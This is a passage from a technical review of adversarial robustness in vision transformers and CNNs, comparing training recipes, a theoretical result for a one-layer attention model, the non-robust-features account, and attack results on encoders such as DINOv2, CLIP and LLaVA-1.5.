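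CutMix and MixUp helped ViT-B on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment hurt it. Adding CutMix and MixUp to the clipped model raised robust accuracy from 48.33% to 49.06% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.53% to 83.16%. Training for 80 epochs instead of 40 brought no improvement and may have reduced robustness.

Clipping was essential in these experiments, but the other choices changed the results on CIFAR-10 only slightly. Shao and colleagues had already reached similar robustness with almost the same model.

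### Weaker attacks at the start of training

Mo and colleagues also designed two methods around the parts that distinguish a transformer from a CNN. Both change how the training attack is built, but only during a warm-up period in the early epochs.

Attention Random Dropping (ARD) acts on the gradient that the attacker uses. In each transformer block, the input z passes through attention A(z), and a skip connection adds the original z back to the result. The gradient can therefore flow backwards either through the attention or straight through the skip connection. ARD randomly closes the attention route:

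$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z'}\left(u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1\right), \qquad z' = A(z) + z$$

Here u is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and p falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the warm-up. The attacker therefore gets no gradient information from the attention layers at first and the full gradient by the end. The forward pass does not change.

Before each attack step, Perturbation Random Masking (PRM) erases the perturbation built up so far on a randomly chosen share of the patches. That share also falls from 1 to 0.

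On CIFAR-10, the two methods together raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.06% to 50.03% and Swin-S's from 44.88% to 46.17%. ConViT-B, a transformer that starts with a soft preference for convolution-like attention, gained much more, rising from 34.21% to 49.33%. But ARD alone lowered Swin-B's accuracy by 2.5 points. In a short 10-epoch run on ImageNet-1K at 4/255, the combination raised ViT-B from 28.81% to 34.62%.

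The largest gains came where plain adversarial training had worked badly, which suggests that weakening early attacks matters more than targeting attention or patches. ARD and PRM both weaken early attacks, much as the ε warm-up of Debenedetti and colleagues does. Mo and colleagues do not compare their methods with that simpler warm-up. They also chose the best of four warm-up lengths for each model, which gives the new methods a small advantage over the baseline.

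### Transformers and CNNs on three datasets

Mo and colleagues then compared Swin models using their recipe with CNNs using standard settings. These are the AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255, without ARD or PRM:

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 million | 49.02% | 61.00% |
| Swin-Ti | 27.5 million | 43.98% | 71.80% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 66.9 million | 51.33% | 62.00% |
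| Swin-S | 48.8 million | 44.88% | 73.80% |

The CNNs led by five to six points on CIFAR-10, but the transformers led by more than ten on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues attribute the reversal to resolution. Swin's design suits large images with objects at several scales, and CIFAR-10's 32×32 images are small and have little variation in scale. The Imagenette gap is far too wide to be due to chance, even with so few test images.

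On ImageNet-1K, Swin-B trained with ARD and PRM had a reported robust accuracy of 38.61% at 4/255, narrowly ahead of WideResNet-50-2 at 38.14%. With ordinary adversarial training, Swin-B reached 37.91%, slightly below the CNN. The Swin-B run lasted only 10 epochs, so it probably understates what the model can do, but it does not show that transformers are better.

### Where the recipes conflict

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend light augmentation and use AdamW, whereas Mo and colleagues recommend CutMix, MixUp and SGD. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) also found heavy augmentation useful on ImageNet itself in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, which introduced the ARES-Bench benchmark. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found the same in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

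| Study | Target data | Starting weights | Attack steps | Preferred augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | Random | 1 (2 for XCiT-L12) | Light |
| Mo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Imagenette | Clean ImageNet-1K model | 10 | CutMix, MixUp |
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | Random | 3 | RandAugment, MixUp |
| Singh and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | Clean ImageNet-1K model | 2 | All four heavy methods |

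Dataset size does not explain the results well, even though a small dataset should benefit more from augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues found light augmentation best on both 100 and 1,000 classes, while Liu and colleagues found heavy augmentation best on all 1,000. Resolution cannot be the whole explanation either, because Mo and colleagues saw similar effects on Imagenette's larger images.

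A model's starting weights explain more. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, training failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues. When they started from a model that already classified clean ImageNet images well, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.6% to 46.5%. A network that already recognises the objects seems better able to cope with distortion and attack at the same time.

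ViT-S responded differently. Clean starting weights raised its score from 31.8% to 39.1%, but heavy augmentation then added only 0.1 points in a 50-epoch run. Extending the run to 300 epochs raised the score to 44.0%. Singh and colleagues conclude that transformers need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. But their main comparison has no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so the longer schedule might have helped even without heavy augmentation.

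Liu and colleagues trained Swin-S from random weights, so a good starting point is not essential. RandAugment raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 49.7%, and adding MixUp raised it to 54.9%. Liu and colleagues used three attack steps where Debenedetti and colleagues mostly used one, and the stronger attack may have kept training from failing. The number of steps matters little with clean starting weights, though. Singh and colleagues trained a modified ConvNeXt-T with heavy augmentation and got 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two.

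The results on weight decay are easier to reconcile. Liu and colleagues found that, with heavy augmentation, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered Swin-S from 55.4% to 53.7%. They argue that the augmentation already prevents overfitting, so weight decay only limits what the model can learn. Debenedetti and colleagues saw their large gain from weight decay after removing the augmentation. Apparently, one form of regularisation can replace the other, and using both can over-regularise the model.

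The best training length probably depends on the dataset. Mo and colleagues found no benefit from longer training on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, while Singh and colleagues found clear gains on ImageNet-1K. Adversarial training tends to overfit when it repeats a small dataset many times.

The disagreement over optimizers is unresolved. Mo and colleagues compared SGD and AdamW only for short fine-tuning from clean weights, with one learning rate and one weight decay for each. Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random weights and used AdamW throughout. SGD may therefore be better for fine-tuning a pre-trained transformer but not for training one from scratch.

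### Modern CNNs with the same recipes

Good training settings put transformers ahead of ResNets but not ahead of newer CNNs, so poor settings may not fully explain why transformers and CNNs first appeared equally robust. With the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T reached 44.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.78% for XCiT-S12, which is about the same size, and 37.90% for DeiT-S. ConvNeXt-T had reached only 0.08% with heavy augmentation and low weight decay, so it needed the light recipe even more than the transformers did.

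XCiT is also not a pure transformer. It turns pixels into patch vectors with a series of 3×3 convolutions, and each block uses two more convolutional layers to exchange information between neighbouring patches. Of these three models, only DeiT-S has no convolutional layers beyond the simple patch projection, and it was the least robust.

Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison. They trained twelve models of their own adversarially on ImageNet-1K at 4/255 and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test pictures:

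| Model | Type | Parameters | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 24 million | 34.1% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 21 million | 43.7% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 57 million | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 48 million | 54.3% |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 47 million | 55.6% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83 million | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 84 million | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84 million | 57.3% |
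| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 189 million | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 187 million | 62.3% |

With better training, ViT-S beat ResNet-50 by almost ten points, whereas small transformers had only tied with ResNet-50 in 2021. Swin also led ConvNeXt at every size, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points, and each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 points. On 5,000 images, Singh and colleagues measured 56.16% for the same Swin-B and 55.82% for the same ConvNeXt-B. Plain ViT-B was seven points behind ConvNeXt-B.

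The differences within each family are therefore larger than the difference between the best transformer and the best CNN. Liu and colleagues suggest that features common to modern designs matter most, such as splitting the input into patches and using larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers. They did not test these features one by one in adversarial training, so this is only a plausible explanation of the ranking.

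Singh and colleagues did isolate one architectural feature, the stem, the part of the network that first turns pixels into vectors. They replaced a ViT's single patch matrix with four small convolutional layers. Each layer halves the grid's width and height, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. The new stem produces the same 14×14 grid of vectors as the patch matrix, and ViT-S grows only from 22.1 to 22.8 million parameters. For ConvNeXt, which starts with 4×4 patches, they used two such layers.

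They trained all models against ℓ∞ attacks only, then also measured robustness to two kinds of attack the models had not trained on. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of their absolute values. The small models in this table trained for 300 epochs and the Base models for 250:

| Model | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | ℓ1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
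| ViT-S | 44.04% | 37.52% | 15.12% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |

The new stem closed most of the gap between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T under the ℓ∞ attack. It also made both models much more robust to the unfamiliar attacks, though Singh and colleagues leave open why. At the larger size, the CNN was slightly more robust to the attack used in training, while the transformer was clearly more robust to the other two. The more robust architecture therefore depends on the attack, and the best transformer in this comparison relies on convolutions in its stem.

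### Adversarial training as data augmentation

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but mild versions raise it for some transformers. RobustART, a 2021 benchmark by Tang and colleagues, reported higher clean accuracy for transformers after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues point out that RobustART trained its models with aligned settings, which makes components easier to compare but leaves the models well below the best available. The reported gain may partly reflect these weak baselines, which are easier to improve.

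Pyramid adversarial training, which Herrmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, aims directly for this benefit. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, it relies on consistent use of dropout and stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training, to avoid the usual loss of performance. The method improved ViT accuracy on ordinary pictures.

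Liu and colleagues found a related effect at the full radius of 4/255. They averaged results over ten sets of unattacked pictures, including sketches, corrupted photographs and unusual viewpoints. Adversarial training raised this average from 35.8% to 39.1% for ViT-B, although accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set fell from 75.8% to 73.4%. The average fell by about five points for Swin-B and six for ConvNeXt-B. Liu and colleagues conjecture that attacked pictures act as extra augmentation for ViT, which gains the most from varied examples because it has the fewest built-in assumptions about images.

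### A theorem for a simplified transformer

All of this evidence is experimental. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) instead analyzes mathematically when adversarial training can succeed on a very simple transformer. Overfitting is benign when a model fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still performs well on new data.

In the paper's data model, an image consists of M patches, each a d-dimensional vector. One patch contains the signal, which is μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. These two vectors are orthogonal and have the same length ‖μ‖. Every other patch is random noise of strength σ, orthogonal to both signals. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), and the attacker may move each patch by up to τ.

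The model has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer w_O, and the sign of its output gives the class:

$$f(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\big(x_l^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}\big)\, X\, W_V\, w_O$$

Training changes only the query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. With N training pictures, the theorem distinguishes two successful regimes:

- If τ is at most about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the query and key vectors, attention learns to pick out the signal patch. Success requires N · SNR² to be at least some constant.
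- If τ is larger than this but still below a constant multiple of ‖μ‖, the attack prevents attention from learning. The weights stay nearly equal across patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model. Training then takes about M times as long, and N · SNR² must be at least of order 1/η, where η is the target training loss.

In both regimes, the robust training loss falls to η, and with high probability the errors on new pictures satisfy

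$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-C d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-C d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2}$$

for some positive constant C. If the attacker can move each patch by half the signal's length, for instance, the exponent in the robust bound shrinks to a quarter of its clean value. A second theorem shows that once τ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%, since the attacker can erase the signal completely.

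The real limit must be lower, with a constant below about 0.71 in the second regime, because the two signals are √2‖μ‖ apart and an attacker with τ of about 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to the midpoint, making the classes indistinguishable. In a small synthetic experiment in the paper, attention focused on the signal at τ = 0.02‖μ‖ and stayed spread out at 0.1‖μ‖, and at 0.5‖μ‖ the training loss did not fall at all.

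The first regime suggests why gradually increasing attack strength might help a transformer, since attention could learn which patches to weight before attacks become strong enough to prevent it. The theorem covers only a fixed τ, though, so this is an extrapolation.

Its assumptions are also far from practice. In real pictures, the evidence for the label is spread over many patches, and the background is often related to the label. Real ViTs have a dozen or more blocks with feed-forward layers, and PGD only approximates the exact worst-case attack in the proof. The proof also requires the vector length d to grow faster than N², where N is the number of training pictures. If we ignore the condition's other factors and read it as d > N², ViT-Base, whose vectors have length 768, already fails it at 28 training pictures.

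The paper includes experiments with a pre-trained ViT-Base on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, where clean and robust accuracy rose with N and SNR, as the theory predicts. But these runs trained only the query, key and value matrices of the last attention layer and froze everything else, so they provide little evidence about how a full transformer learns under attack or which of the competing recipes it needs.

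## The case that larger clean datasets raise accuracy but not robustness

Shao and colleagues concluded that more pre-training data does not make vision transformers more robust, because models pre-trained on more clean images were more accurate but no harder to attack. A good theoretical argument supports this conclusion, and encoders trained on hundreds of millions of images have since proved just as easy to fool. Shao and colleagues' own comparison is weaker evidence, because the models in it differ in much more than data.

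### Why more clean images might not help

Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not an attacker can easily change it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a theory of adversarial examples on this observation. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

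$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the attacker has added the worst allowed perturbation δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The outline of a dog is probably robust, since a faint perturbation cannot change its shape. A fine texture more common in pictures of dogs might predict the label just as well, but changing pixels by a few levels could erase or reverse it. Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends only on how well the features predict the label, so it does not favor the outline for being robust.

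A small example shows why more data would not change this. Suppose each picture consists of two independent measurements. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but if an attacker can shift both measurements by 0.2, the classifier's accuracy falls to 7.6%. A classifier that used only the first measurement would be right 84.1% of the time without an attack and 78.8% with one.

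More training images would help a network estimate the weights 1 and 40 more precisely, but 40 is the right weight for prediction. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. Ordinary training estimates the true parameters of the distribution, and the remaining vulnerability depends only on the distribution. Extra data could even reduce robustness if a network needs many examples to discover the subtler fragile features.

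### Do fragile features really predict the label?

The argument would fail if adversarial examples came from overfitting, because a network trained on too few images might pick up accidental patterns that more images would remove. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether overfitting was the cause by training networks on images with apparently wrong labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Each picture was slightly perturbed so that an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, and its label was changed to that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog may carry the label "ship". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the original test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

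In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be relabeled as a frog. The visible content now consistently indicated the wrong class, but the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on new pictures. Accidental patterns in one training set would not carry over to new pictures, so at least some of what the attack changed must be genuinely predictive.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests why these features would be hard to remove. Many of them may respond to small parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, in which case they would remain predictive in any large collection of dog and cat photographs.

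Different data could still help under this theory, because a feature's usefulness depends on the dataset. A pattern that predicts labels in ImageNet-1K may not do so among the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K. Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Against perturbations of 3/255, robust accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original pictures. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The content of a dataset can therefore affect robustness even without adversarial training, although ordinary photographs still contain the fragile features that this procedure filters out.

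Adversarial examples can also come from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. Crawford and colleagues separate these from fragile features by training four more copies of each network from different random starting points and showing them the attacked pictures. If the copies' outputs also change a lot, the attack has probably altered something that predicts the label, but if they barely change, it has exploited a bug.

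For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255 changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Shao and colleagues compared models mainly at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. If ImageNet models behave similarly, many of the errors at that radius come from bugs, and the argument about predictive features does not show whether more data would remove them.

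### The evidence from pre-trained CNNs

All the plain ViTs in the main comparison by Shao and colleagues had ImageNet-21K pre-training, so these models alone could not show its effect. They therefore added two CNNs pre-trained on even larger collections and compared them with CNNs trained only on ImageNet-1K:

| Model | Extra pre-training images | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
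| ResNet50-swsl | 940 million | 26 million | 81.2% | 8.1% |
| ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl | 100 million | 25 million | 80.3% | 6.5% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | None | 25 million | 77.6% | 13.2% |
| ResNet18 | None | 12 million | 70.0% | 14.3% |

The two models with extra data are the most accurate and the least robust. The robust accuracies come from only 1,000 test pictures, but this sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pictures is

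$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.9 points for ResNet50-swsl and 1.1 points for ResNet50-32x4d. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the 5.1-point gap between the models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 7.8 points. ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl trails ResNet50-32x4d by 6.7 points, with an interval of about 4.1 to 9.3 points. The difference between ResNet18 and ResNet50-32x4d is too small to draw a conclusion from.

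These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test images. Each row reports a single trained network, and a second training run might give a different result. The comparison also depends on one tiny perturbation radius, because at a radius of 0.003 all four models score 0.4% or less under AutoAttack.

ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl and ResNet50-32x4d are the most closely matched pair. They have the same number of parameters and probably the same architecture, since "32x4d" describes a network layout with 32 groups of filters, but they were trained differently. The two pre-trained CNNs used semi-supervised or "semi-weakly supervised" learning, in which a teacher network labels pictures for a student, and were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The teacher's labels or the extra training stage could have lowered robustness, regardless of the number of pictures.

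The CNN results are therefore good evidence that a huge clean dataset does not guarantee robustness. They are weaker evidence about what effect the data had, and weaker still about transformers.

### The same comparison for transformers

The appendix to the study includes several versions of the Base-size ViT, which make a more direct test possible. All four models below have about 87 million parameters and nearly identical architectures:

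| Model | Pre-training beyond ImageNet-1K | Training method | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | Original ViT recipe | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| DeiT-B/16 | None | Strong augmentation | 81.3% | 20.4% |
| Distilled DeiT-B/16 | None | Strong augmentation and a CNN teacher | 81.8% | 42.7% |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | None | Sharpness-aware minimization | 76.7% | 59.8% |

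The effect that extra data seems to have depends on which model is used as the baseline without it. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K seems to double robust accuracy when the baseline is DeiT-B/16, but to lower it by 20 points when the baseline is ViT-SAM-B/16. It makes no clear difference when the baseline is the distilled DeiT, since the gap of 2.9 points is within the sampling error.

None of these interpretations is reliable. DeiT changes the augmentation as well as the data, and its distilled version also learns from a CNN's predictions through an extra token. ViT-SAM uses neither strong augmentation nor extra data, but it minimises a different loss. The choice of attack also matters, since the gap between ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16 shrinks from 19.4 points to 2.3 under 40-step PGD.

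This ViT-B/16 is also unusual for a model with large-scale pre-training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reached 83.97% clean accuracy with the same design and dataset, eight percentage points higher than the version tested here. This model lacks the usual benefit of pre-training, perhaps because of different fine-tuning or image preparation, so it is a poor test of whether that benefit extends to robustness.

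The gap of five to seven points between the CNNs is weak evidence about the effect of data, because the CNNs were trained differently and training choices can clearly matter more than that. Among the transformers in the study's main comparison that were trained only on ImageNet-1K, robust accuracy ranges from 7.9% for Swin-S to 59.8% for ViT-SAM-B/16. Among the plain ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, it ranges from 39.8% for the Base model to 48.1% for the Small one.

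The table also doesn't prove that data has no effect. If extra images had raised the robust accuracy of ResNet50-swsl by five points and its training method had lowered it by ten, the result would look the same. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train one architecture several times with the same recipe, change only the dataset, and test at radii where accuracy is well above zero. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers a wider range of models, with datasets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, but its range alone doesn't isolate the effect because the models also differ in training procedure (supervised, self-supervised and contrastive).

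### Sharpness-aware minimization

The most robust of these transformers owes its lead to a change in training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights that still work well after a small change to the weights themselves:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} L(w+\epsilon,\, x,\, y)\Big]$$

Here w stands for the network's weights, ε is a change to them (not the attack radius), and ρ limits the size of that change. At each update, the optimiser first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. It computes a new gradient there, then returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update them. This steers training away from sharp minima, where the loss is low but rises steeply on all sides.

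SAM's formula resembles adversarial training, except that it perturbs the weights instead of the image, and Shao and colleagues use this similarity to explain the robustness of ViT-SAM. But the two methods seem to protect against different things. When Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with SAM, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. SAM mainly removed bugs, since the share of successful attacks that barely affected the other copies of the network fell from 64.3% to 27.8%.

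SAM did not make the predictive features harder to change. The smallest perturbation that altered them averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) with or without SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) after adversarial training.

ViT-SAM-B/16 shows the same pattern of strong protection at tiny radii and almost none beyond:

| Model | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
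| ViT-SAM-B/16 | 59.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 0.1% |

The gain at small radii is probably real rather than a failure of the attacks, because it also appears in a test that uses no attack. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common prediction. The size of the majority gives an ℓ2 radius within which no perturbation can change that prediction. At a radius of 0.5, Shao and colleagues certified 50.4% of pictures for the SAM-trained ViT and 39.7% for ViT-S/16. All the SAM figures are multiples of 0.4%, which implies about 250 test pictures and an uncertainty of roughly six points, smaller than the 10.7-point gap.

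DeiT-S/16 reached 44.8% in the same test, beating ViT-S/16 with less than half the parameters and no ImageNet-21K pre-training. As before, the model with more data did worse, but the training recipes differ.

### Encoders trained on hundreds of millions of images

Many image systems now start from a general-purpose encoder, a large network that turns pictures into vectors for other models to use. Two examples, both built without adversarial training, are CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabeled pictures.

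These encoders also test whether the weakness comes from training on class labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as the theory suggests. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just perform the supervised task on which Ilyas and colleagues tested them. If they are less useful outside that task, an encoder trained without labels might rely on them less.

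DINOv2 turns out to be just as vulnerable. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, added a simple linear classifier to each of its four sizes and attacked them with 30-step PGD at 8/255 on ImageNet:

| Encoder | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 Base | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 Large | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| DINOv2 Giant | 85.2% | 0.3% |

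A later version with "register" tokens, which give the network extra working space, kept at most 0.9%. The attacks were also milder than the radius suggests, because Pulfer and colleagues limited the typical change to about 2.5 pixel levels. They rounded the results to valid 8-bit images, so the perturbations would survive being saved to a file.

The encoder itself is vulnerable, not just the classifier added to it. In a separate test, the attack used no labels and pushed the encoder's output away from its original direction. The average cosine similarity between the outputs before and after the attack fell to between 0.05 and 0.12, where 1 means no change of direction and 0 means no relation.

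Large encoders do resist accidental image corruption, but this is different from resisting adversarial attacks. According to *Beyond Classification* (2025), DINOv2 handles blur, JPEG compression and greyscale conversion well, but a plain PGD attack ruins its performance. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) likewise describes self-supervised encoders as more robust to image corruptions, but cites earlier work in which DINO's training gave no more protection against adversarial examples than ordinary supervised training did.

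The original CLIP is no more robust. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven CLIP models with 50-step PGD at 8/255, using 513 ImageNet pictures that all seven classified correctly before the attack. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 got every attacked picture wrong, so its true robust accuracy on such pictures is very likely below 0.6%. The other six, all with adversarially trained image encoders, still classified between 3.5% and 30.4% of the attacked pictures correctly.

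An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K also scored 0% under the same attack, on a similar set of images. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images, with no measurable benefit. But the attack's radius of 8/255 is about 31 times the one Shao and colleagues used to compare their models, and it reduces the accuracy of almost any undefended network to zero. These tests rule out substantial robustness from clean data alone, but they could not detect a small improvement.

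Chatbots that accept pictures can also be vulnerable, because many reuse such an encoder. LLaVA-1.5, for example, passes the output of a CLIP encoder trained without adversarial training to a language model. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 averages 1.0 under attack across four captioning and question-answering benchmarks, while two adversarially trained versions average 20.1 and 61.5.

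Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP encoder still answered 57.6% of VQAv2 questions correctly under their attack, while McDonald and colleagues list a score of 0.0 on the same benchmark. The encoder is the same, so the difference probably comes from the attack and the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues made only one attack attempt per picture and kept only questions that every model in the comparison had answered correctly.

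*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also found that PGD lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision by only about ten points, even as the perturbations grew stronger. The model may have resisted the attack, but it is also possible that the attack stopped making progress or that the language model can answer many questions without relying much on the image. The study tentatively attributes the small drop to the model's architecture and training, and concludes that robustness does not necessarily follow from benchmark accuracy.

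## The case that more clean data brings some robustness

Other studies have found that pre-training on more clean data makes models harder to fool, even without adversarial training. The gains are small under attacks that use a model's gradients, and some models get worse. The gains are larger and more consistent on blurred, partly covered or restyled pictures, but accuracy on such pictures does not measure resistance to an attacker who can see the model's weights.

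### The same designs on three datasets

Shao and colleagues compared models that differed in training method as well as data. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, came closer to isolating the effect of data. They tested four ViTs and four ResNets, each in three versions pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M. All versions were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. They used the original teams' saved models instead of training their own, so training length and regularisation may also vary between versions.

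Their attacks could change each pixel by up to one grey level, or 1/255. This is about four times the radius of 0.001 that Shao and colleagues mainly used, but only a quarter of the usual ImageNet radius. FGSM took one step of that size, and PGD took eight steps of an eighth of a grey level each. This is a gentle form of PGD: starting from the original picture, a pixel can move a full grey level only if all eight steps push it in the same direction. These are the accuracies on 1,000 attacked pictures:

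| Model | Parameters | PGD, 1K | PGD, 21K | PGD, JFT | FGSM, 1K | FGSM, 21K | FGSM, JFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 31.3% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 31.5% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% | 43.2% |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% | 26.3% | 41.6% | 40.9% |
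| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 14.7% | 33.5% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% | 22.1% | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% | 23.6% | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 33.3% | 47.2% | 52.7% |

In the ResNet names, the number after the "x" is the width of the layers relative to a standard ResNet.

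All four ResNets were 6 to 12 points more accurate under PGD when pre-trained on JFT-300M rather than the smaller ImageNet-1K. The two smaller ResNets got almost all of this gain from ImageNet-21K, while the two larger ones improved again with JFT-300M.

The transformers were less consistent. ViT-L/16 gained 6.7 points between the smallest and largest datasets. ViT-L/32 reached the best PGD result in the table with ImageNet-21K, then lost most of that gain with JFT-300M. Both versions of ViT-B became easier to attack. ViT-B/16's accuracy under PGD fell from 14.3% to 5.4%, even as its clean accuracy on the same pictures rose from 77.8% to 85.6%. Chance does not explain this 8.9-point fall, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 12 points with 1,000 test pictures.

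Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that pre-training on larger datasets improves robustness to adversarial perturbations. Their figures support this for ResNets and for ViT-L/16, but contradict it for ViT-B. Model size is at best part of the explanation. Small models may be unable to make good use of so many images, and the smallest ResNet also became less robust between ImageNet-21K and JFT-300M, but the larger ViT-L/32 lost even more robustness.

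The extra data also removed the transformers' lead over the ResNets. With ImageNet-1K alone, ViT-B/16 kept 14.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-101x1. With JFT-300M, the ResNet kept 8.1% and the transformer 5.4%.

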